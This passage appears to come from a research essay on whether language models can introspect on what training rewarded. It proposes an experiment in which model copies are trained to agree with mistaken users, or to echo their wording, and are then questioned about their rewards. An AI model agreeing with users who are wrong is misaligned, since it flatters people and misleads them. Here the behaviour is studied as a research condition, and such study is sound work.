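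Models are easier to question reliably than people. Each question can begin a new conversation with the same weights and no memory of earlier questions, so one question can't reveal the answer to the next. Researchers can also interview the model before training without the interview affecting it afterwards, which was impossible with Greenspoon's volunteers.

Even a correct estimate would show only that the model can report its behaviour. To test whether it can report what was rewarded, the researchers could train two more copies, rewarding one for agreeing and the other for repeating the user's wording. Repeating the user's wording often means agreeing, so training could continue until both copies agreed with mistaken users equally often. The researchers would then ask each copy which kind of answer had earned higher scores. If both said "agreeing", the copies could have inferred this from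 their own behaviour or from what people write about chatbots. If each named its own reward, the researchers would still have to check that the second copy wasn't just describing its habit of repeating words.
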